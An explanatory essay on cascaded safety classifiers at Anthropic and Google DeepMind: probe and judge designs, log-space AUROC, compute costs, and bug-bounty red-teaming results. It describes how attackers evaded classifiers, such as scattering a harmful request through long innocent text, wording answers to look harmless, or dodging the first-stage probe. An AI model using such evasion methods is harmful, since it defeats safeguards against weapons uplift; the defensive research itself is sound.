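The training set had about 70,000 prompts, half attempts to get information about building biological weapons and half harmless. Claude 3.5 models wrote all of them from a list of permitted and restricted content like the one in Sharma and colleagues' paper. The restricted content included teaching the model a new cipher, regardless of what the cipher might later be used to hide. The researchers then disguised the examples by translating or encoding them, putting them into jailbreak templates, or supplying the beginning of the assistant's reply.

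About 4,000 of the harmful test prompts were dangerous biology questions in various disguises, some familiar from training and some new. The other 2,500 came from people who had tried to break Anthropic's earlier classifiers in a bug-bounty programme, which had an estimated 183 active participants. The bug-bounty prompts are the more valuable part of the test, because people with a financial incentive devise more inventive attacks than a list of disguises can provide.

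The attacks are still a selected sample, because Cunningham, Peng and colleagues included only those that had drawn a response the earlier system's output classifier flagged as harmful. Attacks that evaded the output classifier are therefore missing, and those might well be the cleverest ones.

The harmless test prompts included OR-Bench, a public collection with many prompts that sound harmful but aren't. The researchers expected far more false alarms on it than on ordinary conversations. The absolute scores therefore probably understate how well the detectors would handle ordinary harmless traffic, but including OR-Bench shouldn't much affect the comparison between detectors.

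### Why the study measures recall at low false positive rates

Accuracy, the share of all prompts that a classifier labels correctly, is nearly useless here. If one prompt in 10,000 is harmful, a classifier that never flags anything is 99.99% accurate.

A common alternative is the AUROC, the area under a curve that plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. It equals the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. Unlike accuracy, it doesn't depend on how rare harmful prompts are. But it gives equal weight to every false positive rate from 0% to 100%, and nobody would run a safeguard that flags half of all harmless prompts. Nine tenths of the plot's area lies at false positive rates above 10%.

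Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used a version of AUROC they call log-space AUROC. It is in effect the average recall over false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, the range where a developer might operate. The scale is logarithmic, so rates from 0.1% to 1% count as much as rates from 1% to 10%. They preferred this to recall at one fixed false positive rate, which they found too noisy.

A later experiment on open models shows that detectors with similar ordinary AUROCs can have very different false positive rates. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, tested detectors on responses from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. A mean probe had an AUROC of 0.982, and a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter text classifier had 0.995. The researchers set each detector's threshold to give a 1% false positive rate on a separate calibration set. On the test set, the probe flagged 3.9%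 of harmless responses and the text classifier flagged 0.2%. The classifier also caught slightly more of the harmful ones. Part of this gap arose because the thresholds didn't carry over well from the calibration set to the test set, a problem a developer would also face.

### Large models generalise better, even when only one layer is new

The single retrained layer was the best of the lightweight detectors when used alone. It came close to the fully retrained XL model and performed about as well as the L model, with roughly a sixth of the L model's compute by the study's illustrative figures. The EMA and suffix probes performed about equally well, so the suffix gave no clear advantage for its extra 3% compute.

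This ranking would have been hard to predict from validation loss, which measures error on examples like those in training. The partly retrained models had much higher validation loss than fully trained models that did equally well on the final test. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues think that a classifier built on a larger model generalises better to unfamiliar prompts, even if it fits familiar ones less closely. Sharma and colleagues had trained classifiers of five sizes and similarly found that the larger input classifiers lost less performance on new kinds of jailbreak, and both results fit the parity argument.

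The ranking of the probes may depend on the data, however. The mean probe, which came last in Anthropic's study, had the highest ordinary AUROC of the four probes that Guan and colleagues tested. Their test conversations were probably shorter, which would remove the mean probe's main weakness. Like Anthropic's study, theirs found that probes are competitive for a small fraction of the compute, though text classifiers detected harm best overall.

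### Results with two stages

The detector that scores best at low false positive rates may not make the best first stage, because the judge can correct the first stage's false alarms. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues therefore varied the share of prompts that each first stage escalated and computed the log-space AUROC of the whole cascade at each level of compute.

The EMA probe and the retrained layer performed best. With either one as the first stage, the cascade used less than a tenth of the compute needed to run the XL classifier on every prompt, without a significant loss of performance. The retrained layer generally did better when the compute budget allowed it, but the EMA probe did better below 5% of the XL model's compute.

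The switch follows from the compute formula. With a budget of 10% of the guarded model's compute, the EMA probe leaves 9.9% for the judge and can escalate 9.9% of harmless prompts, while the retrained layer can escalate 5.75%, which is enough for a good detector. If the budget falls to 5%, the EMA probe can still escalate 4.9%, but the retrained layer can escalate only 0.75%, so it would have to be extremely precise. The L model cannot give a tenfold saving because it uses 25% of the guarded model's compute before the judge runs.

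Kramár and colleagues summarise the study as showing that a cascade gets most of the language model's performance without costing significantly more than the probe. This somewhat understates the cascade's cost. On the illustrative figures, at a tenfold saving, the cascade costs about 100 times as much as the EMA probe alone, and nearly all of that goes to the judge.

Researchers elsewhere were interested in activation probes as a first stage. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, also from June 2025, combined them with language-model monitors to find high-stakes conversations.

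### How a cascade can beat its own judge

In many of the experiments, the cascade performed slightly better than the XL classifier alone over a range of thresholds. This seems odd at first, because adding a weaker model in front of the judge can't increase the number of harmful prompts caught at a given judge threshold. The cascade only flags prompts that the judge would have flagged anyway.

The first stage can, however, remove some of the judge's false alarms. If the judge would wrongly flag a harmless question about vaccines, but the first stage gives it a very low score, the question never reaches the judge. When the two classifiers tend to make different mistakes, a lenient first stage removes many of the judge's false alarms and very few of its true detections. The developer can then lower the judge's threshold and catch more harmful prompts with the same number of false alarms.

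The invented counts below illustrate this for 1,000 harmful and 100,000 harmless prompts. The first stage escalates 99% of the harmful prompts that the judge would flag, but only 40% of the harmless prompts that the judge would flag.

| System | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge alone, strict threshold | 900 | 1,000 |
| Cascade, strict judge threshold | 891 | 400 |
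| Judge alone, looser threshold | 940 | 2,500 |
| Cascade, looser judge threshold | 931 | 1,000 |

At a false positive rate of 1%, the cascade catches 931 harmful prompts, compared with 900 for the judge alone. The cascade therefore scores better on the metric, which compares systems at equal false positive rates.

The size of the effect depends on how much the mistakes overlap. If the first stage escalates 10% of all harmless prompts and its mistakes are unrelated to the judge's, only 100 of the judge's 1,000 false alarms remain. If it escalates every harmless prompt that the judge wrongly flags, all 1,000 remain, and the cascade can at best match the judge's accuracy.

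Cunningham, Peng and colleagues think uncorrelated errors cause the gain, but they didn't measure how much the errors overlapped. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues later found that a probe's scores correlated less with an external classifier's than two external classifiers' scores did with each other. This supports the explanation only indirectly, because they measured the correlation on jailbreak attempts and the gain comes from mistakes on harmless prompts.

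The gain isn't guaranteed in other settings. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), cheap models graded texts against a rubric and passed their less confident verdicts to a more expensive grader. Such a cascade improves on the expensive grader only where the cheap one is confidently right and the expensive one is wrong. For one of the cheap models, the best cascade for each ordinal test panel had at most 14 such cases. Shared mistakes were most common among the verdicts the cheap model was most confident about, which are the ones the cascade keeps. The paper also notes that gains are overstated when researchers pick the threshold on the evaluation data. This could explain some of the small improvement in Anthropic's curves.

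An attacker could also reverse the result. If someone found a way to disguise harmful prompts that lowered the first stage's recall to 50% but left the judge's unchanged, the cascade in the bottom row of the table would catch 470 of 1,000 harmful prompts, compared with 900 for the judge alone. It would still flag 1,000 harmless ones. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement on a fixed test set may not carry over if attacks that reliably avoid triggering the first stage are easier to find.

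### What the study left to red-teaming

The study deliberately used a simple, one-sided cascade that ignored the first stage's score once a prompt had reached the judge. With a high threshold, this design can perform worse than the first stage alone, because the developer ignores everything the first stage scored as only mildly suspicious. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues suggest either including the first-stage score in the final decision, as Anthropic's later production system does, or making the cascade two-sided.

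Anthropic's comparison may also understate how well small models can perform, because each one was trained on an amount of data proportional to its size. A company that planned to run a small classifier on all its traffic could train it for much longer, or train it to imitate a larger classifier. Either could make the small classifier a better choice than a probe.

The results cover only one kind of weapon and come from Claude 3 Sonnet models, which were a generation old in June 2025. Because the detectors process only prompts, they can't catch a harmful answer to a prompt that looks innocent.

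The most serious gap is that nobody had attacked these detectors. The bug-bounty participants attacked Claude 3.5 models behind different classifiers, without knowing about the probes or having access to them. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that probes could do relatively worse under direct attack, partly because they are built into the model the attacker is manipulating. A jailbreak that changes how the model represents a request might get past both the model's refusals and the probe, whereas a separate classifier has its own representation of the text.

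Red-teaming therefore had to establish whether the EMA probe and the retrained layer would still outperform small models once attackers targeted them, and whether the cascade would still perform as well as the judge alone. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues say such testing would be necessary before any real deployment. By January 2026, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues had put a newer cascade, with a probe as its first stage, through more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming.

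## Constitutional Classifiers++ at Anthropic

Anthropic reached that cascade in four steps, and *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which appeared at the ICLR 2026 machine learning conference, describes each one. The company began with separate classifiers for inputs and outputs, merged them into one that reads both, put a classifier that needs less compute in front of it, and finally replaced that first-stage classifier with an activation probe. All four systems are meant to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic paid outsiders to attack every system, so the paper can compare how often people broke each one, which a fixed test set can't measure. The attackers found only 21 serious vulnerabilities in total, which weakens the comparison.

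### What separate classifiers missed

Anthropic started from its own version of the design by Sharma and colleagues. A classifier fine-tuned from Claude 3.5 Haiku screened the user's input, and a smaller one screened the model's output as it was generated. Neither classifier had access to the text the other screened.

Attackers exploited this in two ways. Some scattered a harmful request through a long, innocent-looking input, so that nothing stood out until the model combined the pieces. Others got the model to word its answer so that it looked harmless without the question. The input and output could each pass their own check, and the harm was recognizable only when the two were read together.

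These tricks also make the model perform worse, since it has to solve a puzzle on top of the actual task. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues measured this effect by testing Claude Opus 4 on graduate-level science questions from the GPQA Diamond test under two attacks of this general type. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under the other, not far above the 25% that guessing would give on four-option questions. A model this impaired would give poor advice on weapons. But the two attacks reduced accuracy by very different amounts, and attackers could probably find others that reduce it less.

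### Reading the question and the answer together

Anthropic's fix was an exchange classifier. It first scores the prompt alone, as an input classifier would. It then scores the response in batches of tokens as the model produces them, each time with the whole conversation as context. Prompt caching stores the computation for text the classifier has already processed, so it doesn't have to reprocess the earlier text for every batch.

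Anthropic found that its input classifier already worked well on whole exchanges, so it used that classifier without retraining it and dropped the output classifier. A Haiku-sized model, rather than a smaller one, now had to read all the outputs, and the whole system used about 50% more compute.

Anthropic tested it with a bounty programme. Participants used the guarded model's API to look for a single strategy that would draw detailed answers to eight CBRN questions. Language models graded each answer against a list of key points. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as high as one from a model without safeguards. An attack counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it succeeded on more than five questions. Maximum rewards ranged from $25,000 to $35,000.

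Participants found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in the last-generation system over 695,000 queries and 2 in the exchange classifier over 226,000, or slightly less than half as many per query. The two systems guarded different models (Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4), but the researchers don't think this matters much because earlier work had found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers.

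The added context was probably the main reason for this improvement, given the attacks that had worked before. But the exchange classifier also used a larger model to read outputs, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes. If the safety–capability parity argument is right, the larger model alone would have produced some improvement.

### The first cascade

Anthropic built a cascade because its new safeguard needed 50% more compute than its predecessor, which was hard to justify on every exchange. Both stages were exchange classifiers. Anthropic fine-tuned the judge from the newer Claude Haiku 4.5 and the first stage from an internal model about a third of the judge's size that needed about a third of the compute. It set the first stage's threshold to flag the vast majority of examples from internal red-teaming, which sent about 10% of traffic to the judge.

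Those two numbers are enough to work out where the money went. If the first stage costs 1 unit per exchange, the judge costs 3, and the average cost is

1 + 0.10 × 3 = 1.3

The first-stage classifier was meant to use little compute, but it accounted for 1 / 1.3, or 77%, of the total, which matches the figure in the paper. Reducing the first stage's compute could have saved up to 77% of the total, while halving the escalation rate would have saved only about 12%.

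The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier before it, but the cascade accounts for only part of that reduction. By the formula, running the judge on everything would take 3 units of compute, compared with 1.3 for the cascade, so the cascade reduces compute by a factor of about 2.3. The paper attributes a threefold reduction to the updated second-stage classifier alone, which leaves a factor of only 1.8 for the cascade. The two estimates differ slightly, perhaps because the inputs are rounded. By either estimate, a newer model and better software saved at least as much compute as the cascade did.

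Red-teamers found 5 high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, almost exactly the exchange classifier's rate. This suggests that the cascade as a whole was about as robust as the exchange classifier, but it doesn't isolate the effect of screening with a weaker model, because the judge also changed from Claude 3.5 Haiku to Haiku 4.5. Haiku 4.5 may well be the better judge, so the second stage could have made up for robustness lost at the first. Anthropic didn't run a bounty on the new judge alone, so there is no way to tell whether this happened.

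### A probe for unfinished text

The first stage accounted for 77% of the compute, so an activation probe was the obvious thing to try there. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had already found that probes are competitive with small models at classifying prompts. Classifying exchanges is harder because a system that can interrupt an answer has to score it before it is complete.

The new probe is linear like the earlier ones, but it takes activations from every layer of the guarded model instead of just one. At each token it produces a logit, a raw score that is above zero when the estimated probability of harm is above one half. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report that a probe on all layers of Google's open 27-billion-parameter Gemma model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running even the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model as a separate classifier needs about 8 billion, some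 20,000 times as many.

The probe worked best when it used all the layers, and the attack success rate rose as the researchers removed layers. They don't explain why. A plausible reason is that some layers mostly carry information about the wording so far and others about what the answer will go on to say, and a probe that classifies text before it is complete needs whichever signal appears first.

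One of the two unusual features of the training is that it includes smoothing, which the EMA probe applied only in use. During training, the new probe averages its logits over a sliding window of 16 tokens, and the training targets apply to this average. A 2,000-token answer gives a classifier nearly 2,000 chances to raise a false alarm, and one is enough to interrupt the answer. Averaging makes it much less likely that a single stray token will trigger a false alarm. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens did worse. In use, the probe replaces the window with an exponential moving average, which requires storing only one number instead of the last 16 scores.

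The other feature is the loss function, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. The training labels apply to whole exchanges, so an answer that turns dangerous in its third paragraph is labelled "harmful" from its first word. An ordinary loss would penalise the probe for correctly scoring the first two paragraphs as harmless. Since harmless exchanges often begin in the same way, the probe would learn to give such openings an uninformative probability of around 50%.

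Cunningham, Wei and colleagues instead weight the loss at each position t by the smoothed logit z(t) at that position:

weight(t) = exp(z(t) / τ) / sum of exp(z / τ) over all positions

They set the temperature τ to 1. Positions with high scores then count for nearly everything and positions with low scores for almost nothing. Here is what this does to an invented exchange with only three positions, whose smoothed logits are −4, −4 and +3:

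| True label | Ordinary average loss | Softmax-weighted loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | 2.70 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 1.03 | 3.04 |

If the exchange is harmful, the probe worked correctly, giving the opening low scores and the end a high one. The ordinary loss is still large, almost entirely because of the low scores on the opening, while the weighted loss is close to zero. If the exchange is harmless, the +3 is a false alarm that could have interrupted a legitimate answer, and the weighted loss is about three times the ordinary loss. Training with the weighted loss therefore strongly penalizes the mistakes that matter when text is scored in real time.

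Each change helped on its own, and combining them worked best. The combination also beat an approach from Sharma and colleagues that uses the highest score so far as the prediction. Using the maximum matches how an interrupting classifier behaves, but each example then trains the probe on only one position, which makes training less reliable.

The researchers tested the classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teamers, none of whom had contributed to the classifiers' training data. They set each classifier's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. At that setting, the best probe missed about 1.4% of attacks. It did better than the earlier cascade's small first-stage model and almost as well as the Haiku 4.5 classifier that was that cascade's judge.

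It also flagged more harmless scientific requests, which in a first stage mostly means some extra calls to the judge.

### Why the system averages two scores

In the cascades so far, the judge had the last word and the first stage's score no longer counted once an exchange had reached it. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had suggested keeping that score, and the production system does. For an escalated exchange, the final score is

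final logit = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

so the probe has slightly more influence than a full language model that costs thousands of times as much.

Averaging helps to the extent that the two make different mistakes. Imagine two classifiers of equal quality whose scores contain random errors of the same size. Averaging leaves the typical gap between harmful and harmless exchanges as it was, but shrinks the error to

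√((1 + r) / 2)

times its former size, where r is the correlation between the errors. Say that, for either classifier alone, harmful exchanges score 5 standard deviations above harmless ones on average, and that errors follow a normal distribution. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, one classifier alone would miss 2.8% of harmful exchanges. Averaging it with a near-copy (r = 0.9) brings this down to 2.1%. With a partner that differs more (r = 0.5), the miss rate falls to 0.4%.

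The experiments roughly fit this pattern. Combining two external language models of different sizes gave a modest gain, while combining the probe with the Haiku 4.5 classifier gave a large one. The lower correlation between the probe's scores and an external classifier's, mentioned earlier, is also consistent with this. The researchers chose the best weights for each pair on the same data they used for testing, which slightly inflates the results for all the combinations. This can't explain much of the large gain, since weighting the probe and the classifier equally did almost as well.

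Because the two scores are averaged, an attacker who fools only the judge may still fail. If the judge's logit is −2, which would clear the exchange by itself, and the probe's is +3, the weighted average is +0.75, and a system with a threshold of zero would refuse. Averaging doesn't stop an attack that keeps the probe's score below the escalation threshold, because the judge then never scores the exchange. The probe also tends to score harmless science too high, and averaging carries some of that error into final decisions.

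On the fixed set of jailbreaks, a cascade that ran the probe first and averaged scores was more robust than running the Haiku 4.5 classifier on all traffic. It used a hundredth of the compute, which implies that it escalated about 1% of exchanges. In production, Anthropic escalated more than five times that share.

### What the production system costs

The production version guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a probe on that model's activations and a judge fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran it in shadow deployment from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, recording its decisions on real traffic without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the judge, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%, which would have been refused in live use. More than 99% of the escalated exchanges turned out to be acceptable.

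If the last-generation system uses 100 units of compute, the production system uses 3.5. The first cascade used 27.8, of which its first stage took about 21.4 and the judge 6.4. The judge ran on 10% of traffic, so judging everything would take about 64 units. The production system judges 5.5% of traffic, which takes 3.5 units. That equals its published total, so the probe adds no visible compute. Nearly nine tenths of the saving over the first cascade came from removing the old first stage, and the rest from escalating less.

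In its summary of the work, Anthropic says that the system adds about 1% to compute when applied to Claude Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the original Constitutional Classifiers. The percentage is presumably higher for Sonnet 4.5, the model that the system actually guards, because the judge uses the same amount of compute whatever model it guards, and Anthropic's Sonnet models are smaller and less expensive than its Opus models.

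The refusal figures need similar care. Anthropic describes 0.05% as an 87% drop, because the system that Sharma and colleagues published refused 0.38% of production traffic. But the last-generation system in the new paper had already brought this down to 0.073%, and the two systems in between refused less than the production system does:

| System | Relative compute | Refusals on production traffic | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | 95% interval |
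| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last generation | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| First cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
| Production system | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

The production system used one-eighth of the compute of the first cascade but refused about 40% more often, which is 14 more refusals per 100,000 exchanges. The extra refusals could come from the probe's sensitivity to scientific content, a different threshold, or different traffic, since the systems ran on different models at different times.

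### How certain the ranking is

The paper says the production system has the strongest robustness of the four. The point estimates agree, but they rest on very few events.

The last column of the table gives Poisson intervals, a standard way to show how much a count of rare events could vary by chance. For one observed vulnerability, the upper limit is the expected count at which the chance of seeing one or none is 2.5%. That count is 5.57, because e^(−5.57) × (1 + 5.57) ≈ 0.025. The lower limit, 0.025, is the expected count at which the chance of seeing one or more is 2.5%. Dividing both limits by 198,000 queries gives a range of 0.1 to 28.1 per million, which contains the estimates for all the other systems.

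All four intervals overlap, but that doesn't rule out a real difference between systems. Comparing the two extremes, the last-generation and production systems, gives weak evidence of an improvement. They had 14 vulnerabilities between them, and the production system received 22% of their combined queries. If both were equally easy to break, the production system would have one or none of the 14 about 15% of the time. The evidence for ranking the production system above the first cascade is weaker still.

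Together, the three systems built on exchange classifiers had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the previous generation's rate. If there were no real difference, a split at least this lopsided in their favour would happen about 4.5% of the time. So exchange classifiers are probably better than separate input and output classifiers. It is unclear from these numbers whether a cascade is more or less robust than a single exchange classifier.

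Even these intervals are too narrow, because they treat queries as independent when one person sends thousands of them while working on a single idea. A few talented participants can also change the result of a campaign. Anthropic changed the rules between campaigns too. Before testing the first cascade, it replaced four of the eight questions, showed participants the old questions with their grading criteria, and shifted rewards towards attacks that worked on more questions. Some of these changes should make attacks easier to find, so the later systems may be better than their rates suggest, though by an unknown amount.

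The production system used 3.5% of the last generation's compute, and there is no sign that it is easier to break. For a developer deciding whether to use a cascade, these results matter more than whether the system ranks first or third.

### Discovery times and universal jailbreaks

The paper also reports how long attacks took to find, based mostly on participants' own estimates. Four of the 13 attacks on the last-generation system worked on all eight questions, and these took an average of 27 hours each. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours. All five high-risk vulnerabilities in the first cascade took an average of 33 hours to find, less than for the exchange classifier.

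The single vulnerability in the production system took 30 hours to find, which the paper calls the highest minimum discovery time of the four systems. This is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because the fastest of 13 discoveries will usually be faster than the only discovery in a smaller campaign, even if the two systems are equally hard to break. The paper warns that every measure except the rate per query depends heavily on how much red-teaming each system received.

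The central claim is that nobody found a universal jailbreak for the production system in an estimated 1,736 hours of trying. However, the paper uses two standards for "universal". Its formal definition requires a strategy that works on a majority of the target questions, which the one high-risk vulnerability would meet, since it must have worked on at least six of eight. The claim holds only under the stricter standard, which requires answers to all eight questions at half the detail of an unguarded model. Eight answers would help an attacker more than six, but six would still help a lot.

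According to a footnote, bounty participants also found no jailbreak that worked on all eight questions for the first cascade. Expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, though it took them substantial effort and automated tools. The production system's clean result comes from the same kind of bounty, so it gives no assurance about what better-equipped attackers can do.

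Anthropic has given government red-teamers from the US and UK AI institutes direct access to its classifiers' scores, so that they could see how close each attempt came and refine it. In an October 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, the company compared an automated red-teaming system with bounties it had run against its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. The comparison covered eight questions and three generations of production classifiers. Of the 24 combinations, the automated system beat the best human submission in 23 and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, compared with weeks or months for the bounties.

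The update doesn't give a count of vulnerabilities, so it can't go into the table, but it suggests that the bounty counts are lower bounds. If an automated tool can beat the best human submission within two days, then the rate of one vulnerability per 198,000 queries depends as much on who was searching as on the classifiers. Anthropic can also benefit from the tool by running it before a release and using the results as training data.

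### Where Anthropic runs these classifiers now

By July 2026, Anthropic had extended the design beyond CBRN weapons to cyber attacks. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released that month, describes a cascade that closely follows the one in the paper. A probe on the model's activations screens all traffic and escalates what it flags to a separate language model. The system then combines the two verdicts to decide whether to block the conversation. Anthropic trained these classifiers on harmful cyber exchanges and on attacks from automated red-teamers, with extra weight on long agentic tasks.

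The card says that the cyber classifier from Claude Fable 5, a more capable model released in June, also applies to Opus 5, except that Opus 5 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs, where attackers more often have to search. Fable 5 therefore presumably uses the same two stages. For chemical and biological weapons, the card lists "real-time classifier guards" for Opus 5, with the same protections as for Opus 4.8, but doesn't describe their stages.

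Later models reuse or extend these safeguards. According to the model summaries on Anthropic's Transparency Hub (Anthropic, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 have the same automated chemical and biological filters as Opus 5, while Claude Opus 5.5 has broader filters that also restrict dual-use biology research.

What happens after a flag depends on the model:

| Model | Release (2026) | Domains | Result of a flag |
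| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | June | Cyber attacks, biology, development of frontier language models | An Opus model answers instead |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | Cyber attacks, chemical and biological weapons | Block |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | Chemical and biological weapons, dual-use biology research | Restricted access |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September | Chemical and biological weapons | Block |
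| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October | Chemical and biological weapons | Block |

(The table lists only the domains that these documents clearly tie to classifiers or filters, so some models may have more.)

The fallback on Fable 5 makes false positives less harmful. A user whose harmless question triggers the classifier still gets an answer, just from a less capable model, so Anthropic can flag many more exchanges. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. At that breadth, the classifier worked much like OpenAI's topic filter, except that a flagged exchange went to a weaker model instead of a closer check.

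In August, Anthropic reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in its tests after it rewrote the classifier's list of permitted and restricted content and retrained the classifier. Questions about symptoms or lab results should now mostly stay with Fable 5. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, and Anthropic says this makes Fable 5 unsuitable for professional drug development.

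The cyber classifiers have a similar safety margin. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories, from prohibited uses such as ransomware to benign ones such as fixing a known bug. It intends to block the prohibited category and, for now, work such as penetration testing that is legitimate only with authorisation. It also blocks a large fraction of the "low-risk dual use" category, which it doesn't consider very dangerous, so that the classifiers miss fewer risky requests. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Axios reported at launch that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" and expected fallbacks on benign requests to decline over time.

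Sonnet 4.5's 0.05% refusal rate doesn't predict how often these newer systems will refuse, because it applies to a narrow domain that few people ask about, whereas security comes up constantly in programming. Opus 5 blocks much less defensive coding than Fable 5, while its classifiers catch nearly as many harmful requests, according to Anthropic's tests. Security professionals who run into blocks can apply for exemptions through a verification programme.

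External testers had little success against Opus 5's cyber safeguards. Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours and completed one of the example tasks, using prompts so specific to that task that Anthropic doesn't expect them to work on others. 10a Labs spent about 16 hours and completed none, and an automated attacker from Gray Swan failed all 150 attempts at each task. These efforts were short compared with the paper's 1,736 hours of testing, and breaking the first cascade took experts with automated tools.

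A flag can also contribute to a later investigation. Anthropic monitors traffic offline as well as in real time. In its roadmap, it aims to have a system by January 2027 that can investigate coordinated attacks across many users with little or no human involvement.

The classifiers only help if they are running. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found during development that infrastructure bugs could act as jailbreaks, and they recommend testing the system end to end as a security measure. Anthropic has since disclosed a much larger gap of this sort. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company said in August 2026 that its biological weapons classifiers had not covered contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026.

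## Google DeepMind's probes and language-model judges for Gemini

Google DeepMind built its cascade to detect prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with a cyber attack. Kramár and colleagues trained activation probes for this task. Harmful and harmless requests look very similar here, because someone who asks how the 2017 Equifax breach worked, or wants a program checked for weaknesses, uses much of the same vocabulary as an attacker. Like Anthropic's 2025 study, this one covers only prompts, not the model's answers.

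### How the probe and the judge divide the traffic

Unlike Anthropic's one-sided cascades, Google's is two-sided. The probe's classification is final for prompts with very high or very low scores, and the judge decides only on the prompts that score in between.

The probe feeds activations from a single layer halfway through the model into a small neural network. The judge is an ordinary Gemini model with a fixed prompt that explains what to look for. Kramár and colleagues tried three judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Flash and Pro, listed here from least to most capable.

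A prompted judge needs no training, but it returns a verdict instead of a score. Google therefore can't adjust the judge's threshold, or average its output with the probe's score as Anthropic does. The researchers could only reword the prompt, and none of the eight other wordings they tried produced both fewer misses and fewer false alarms than the original.

### Why long prompts break simple probes

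Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, and a harmful request may be only a couple of dozen tokens long. To test this case, the researchers combined short requests with whole repositories of open-source code. They placed the harmful requests at the start, at the end, or just before the last repository. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

A linear probe that averages over all tokens missed 99.13% of the long attacks. The mean probe in Anthropic's 2025 study had the same weakness, but it is far worse here because twenty harmful tokens make up about 0.002% of a 900,000-token prompt.

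An attention probe should do better, because it learns which tokens deserve more weight. With one attention head, its score is

score = sum of exp(a(j)) × v(j) / sum of exp(a(j))

where v(j) is the evidence of harm at token j and a(j) determines how much that token counts. But even tiny weights add up over enough tokens. Suppose each of 20 harmful tokens gets 3,000 times the weight of an ordinary one. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the harmful ones then hold 98% of the total weight. In a prompt of 900,000 they hold 6%. The attention probe in the study missed 87.88% of the long attacks. (The paper at one point describes this weakness as overtriggering, but in its results the probe raised no false alarms on long harmless prompts at all.)

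Taking a maximum avoids the dilution, since harmless text can't lower the highest score. One such design, which Kramár and colleagues call MultiMax, applies several learned scoring functions, takes each one's highest value anywhere in the prompt and adds these values. But as with the EMA probe, high scores can arise by chance, and this is more likely in longer prompts. If each token had a one-in-a-million chance of setting off a false alarm, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens would set one off 0.1% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens about 59% of the time.

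The researchers chose a compromise design for further experiments. It slides a ten-token window along the prompt, computes an attention-weighted average inside each window, and uses the highest average. Twenty harmful tokens in a row will fill a window however long the prompt is, while the other nine tokens in a window will usually dilute a stray high score.

| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
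| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear, averaged | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Anthropic's EMA probe | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Ten-token windows (selected) | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% |

The EMA probe finds long attacks well but, as suspected, it also produces many false positives. It flagged more than one in eight long harmless prompts and 75.41% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

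The last row shows that an ordinary attention probe can handle long prompts if it is trained on some. Including them made training 22 times as expensive, because the activations for million-token prompts don't fit in the accelerator chips' memory. The windowed probe gets most of the benefit from training on short examples alone. But on public datasets with no such jump in length, ordinary attention probes did slightly better than the windowed probe in tests with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model.

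These long attacks were also easy to detect because each harmful request stayed in one piece. Some attackers of Anthropic's classifiers instead scattered a request through a long text. Google's closest test used conversations that begin innocently and turn malicious over several turns, and the selected probe missed 26.25% of them. The short window may not be the main reason, since the activations at each token also carry information about earlier text, and only 41 of the 3,175 training examples were multi-turn attacks.

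### What the error figure measures

Kramár and colleagues rank classifiers by a weighted average of their error rates on different test sets. False positive rates on ordinary traffic have a weight of 50, miss rates on attacks 5, and false positive rates on harmless security questions 2. The last weight is low because the researchers consider it acceptable to block an occasional security question.

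A one-point rise in false alarms on a set of ordinary prompts therefore counts as much as a ten-point rise in misses on a set of attacks. But attacks are rare. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, the one-point rise blocks about 100 more harmless prompts per 10,000, while the ten-point rise lets through an average of 0.1 more attacks. On that assumption, one missed attack counts about as much as 1,000 false alarms.

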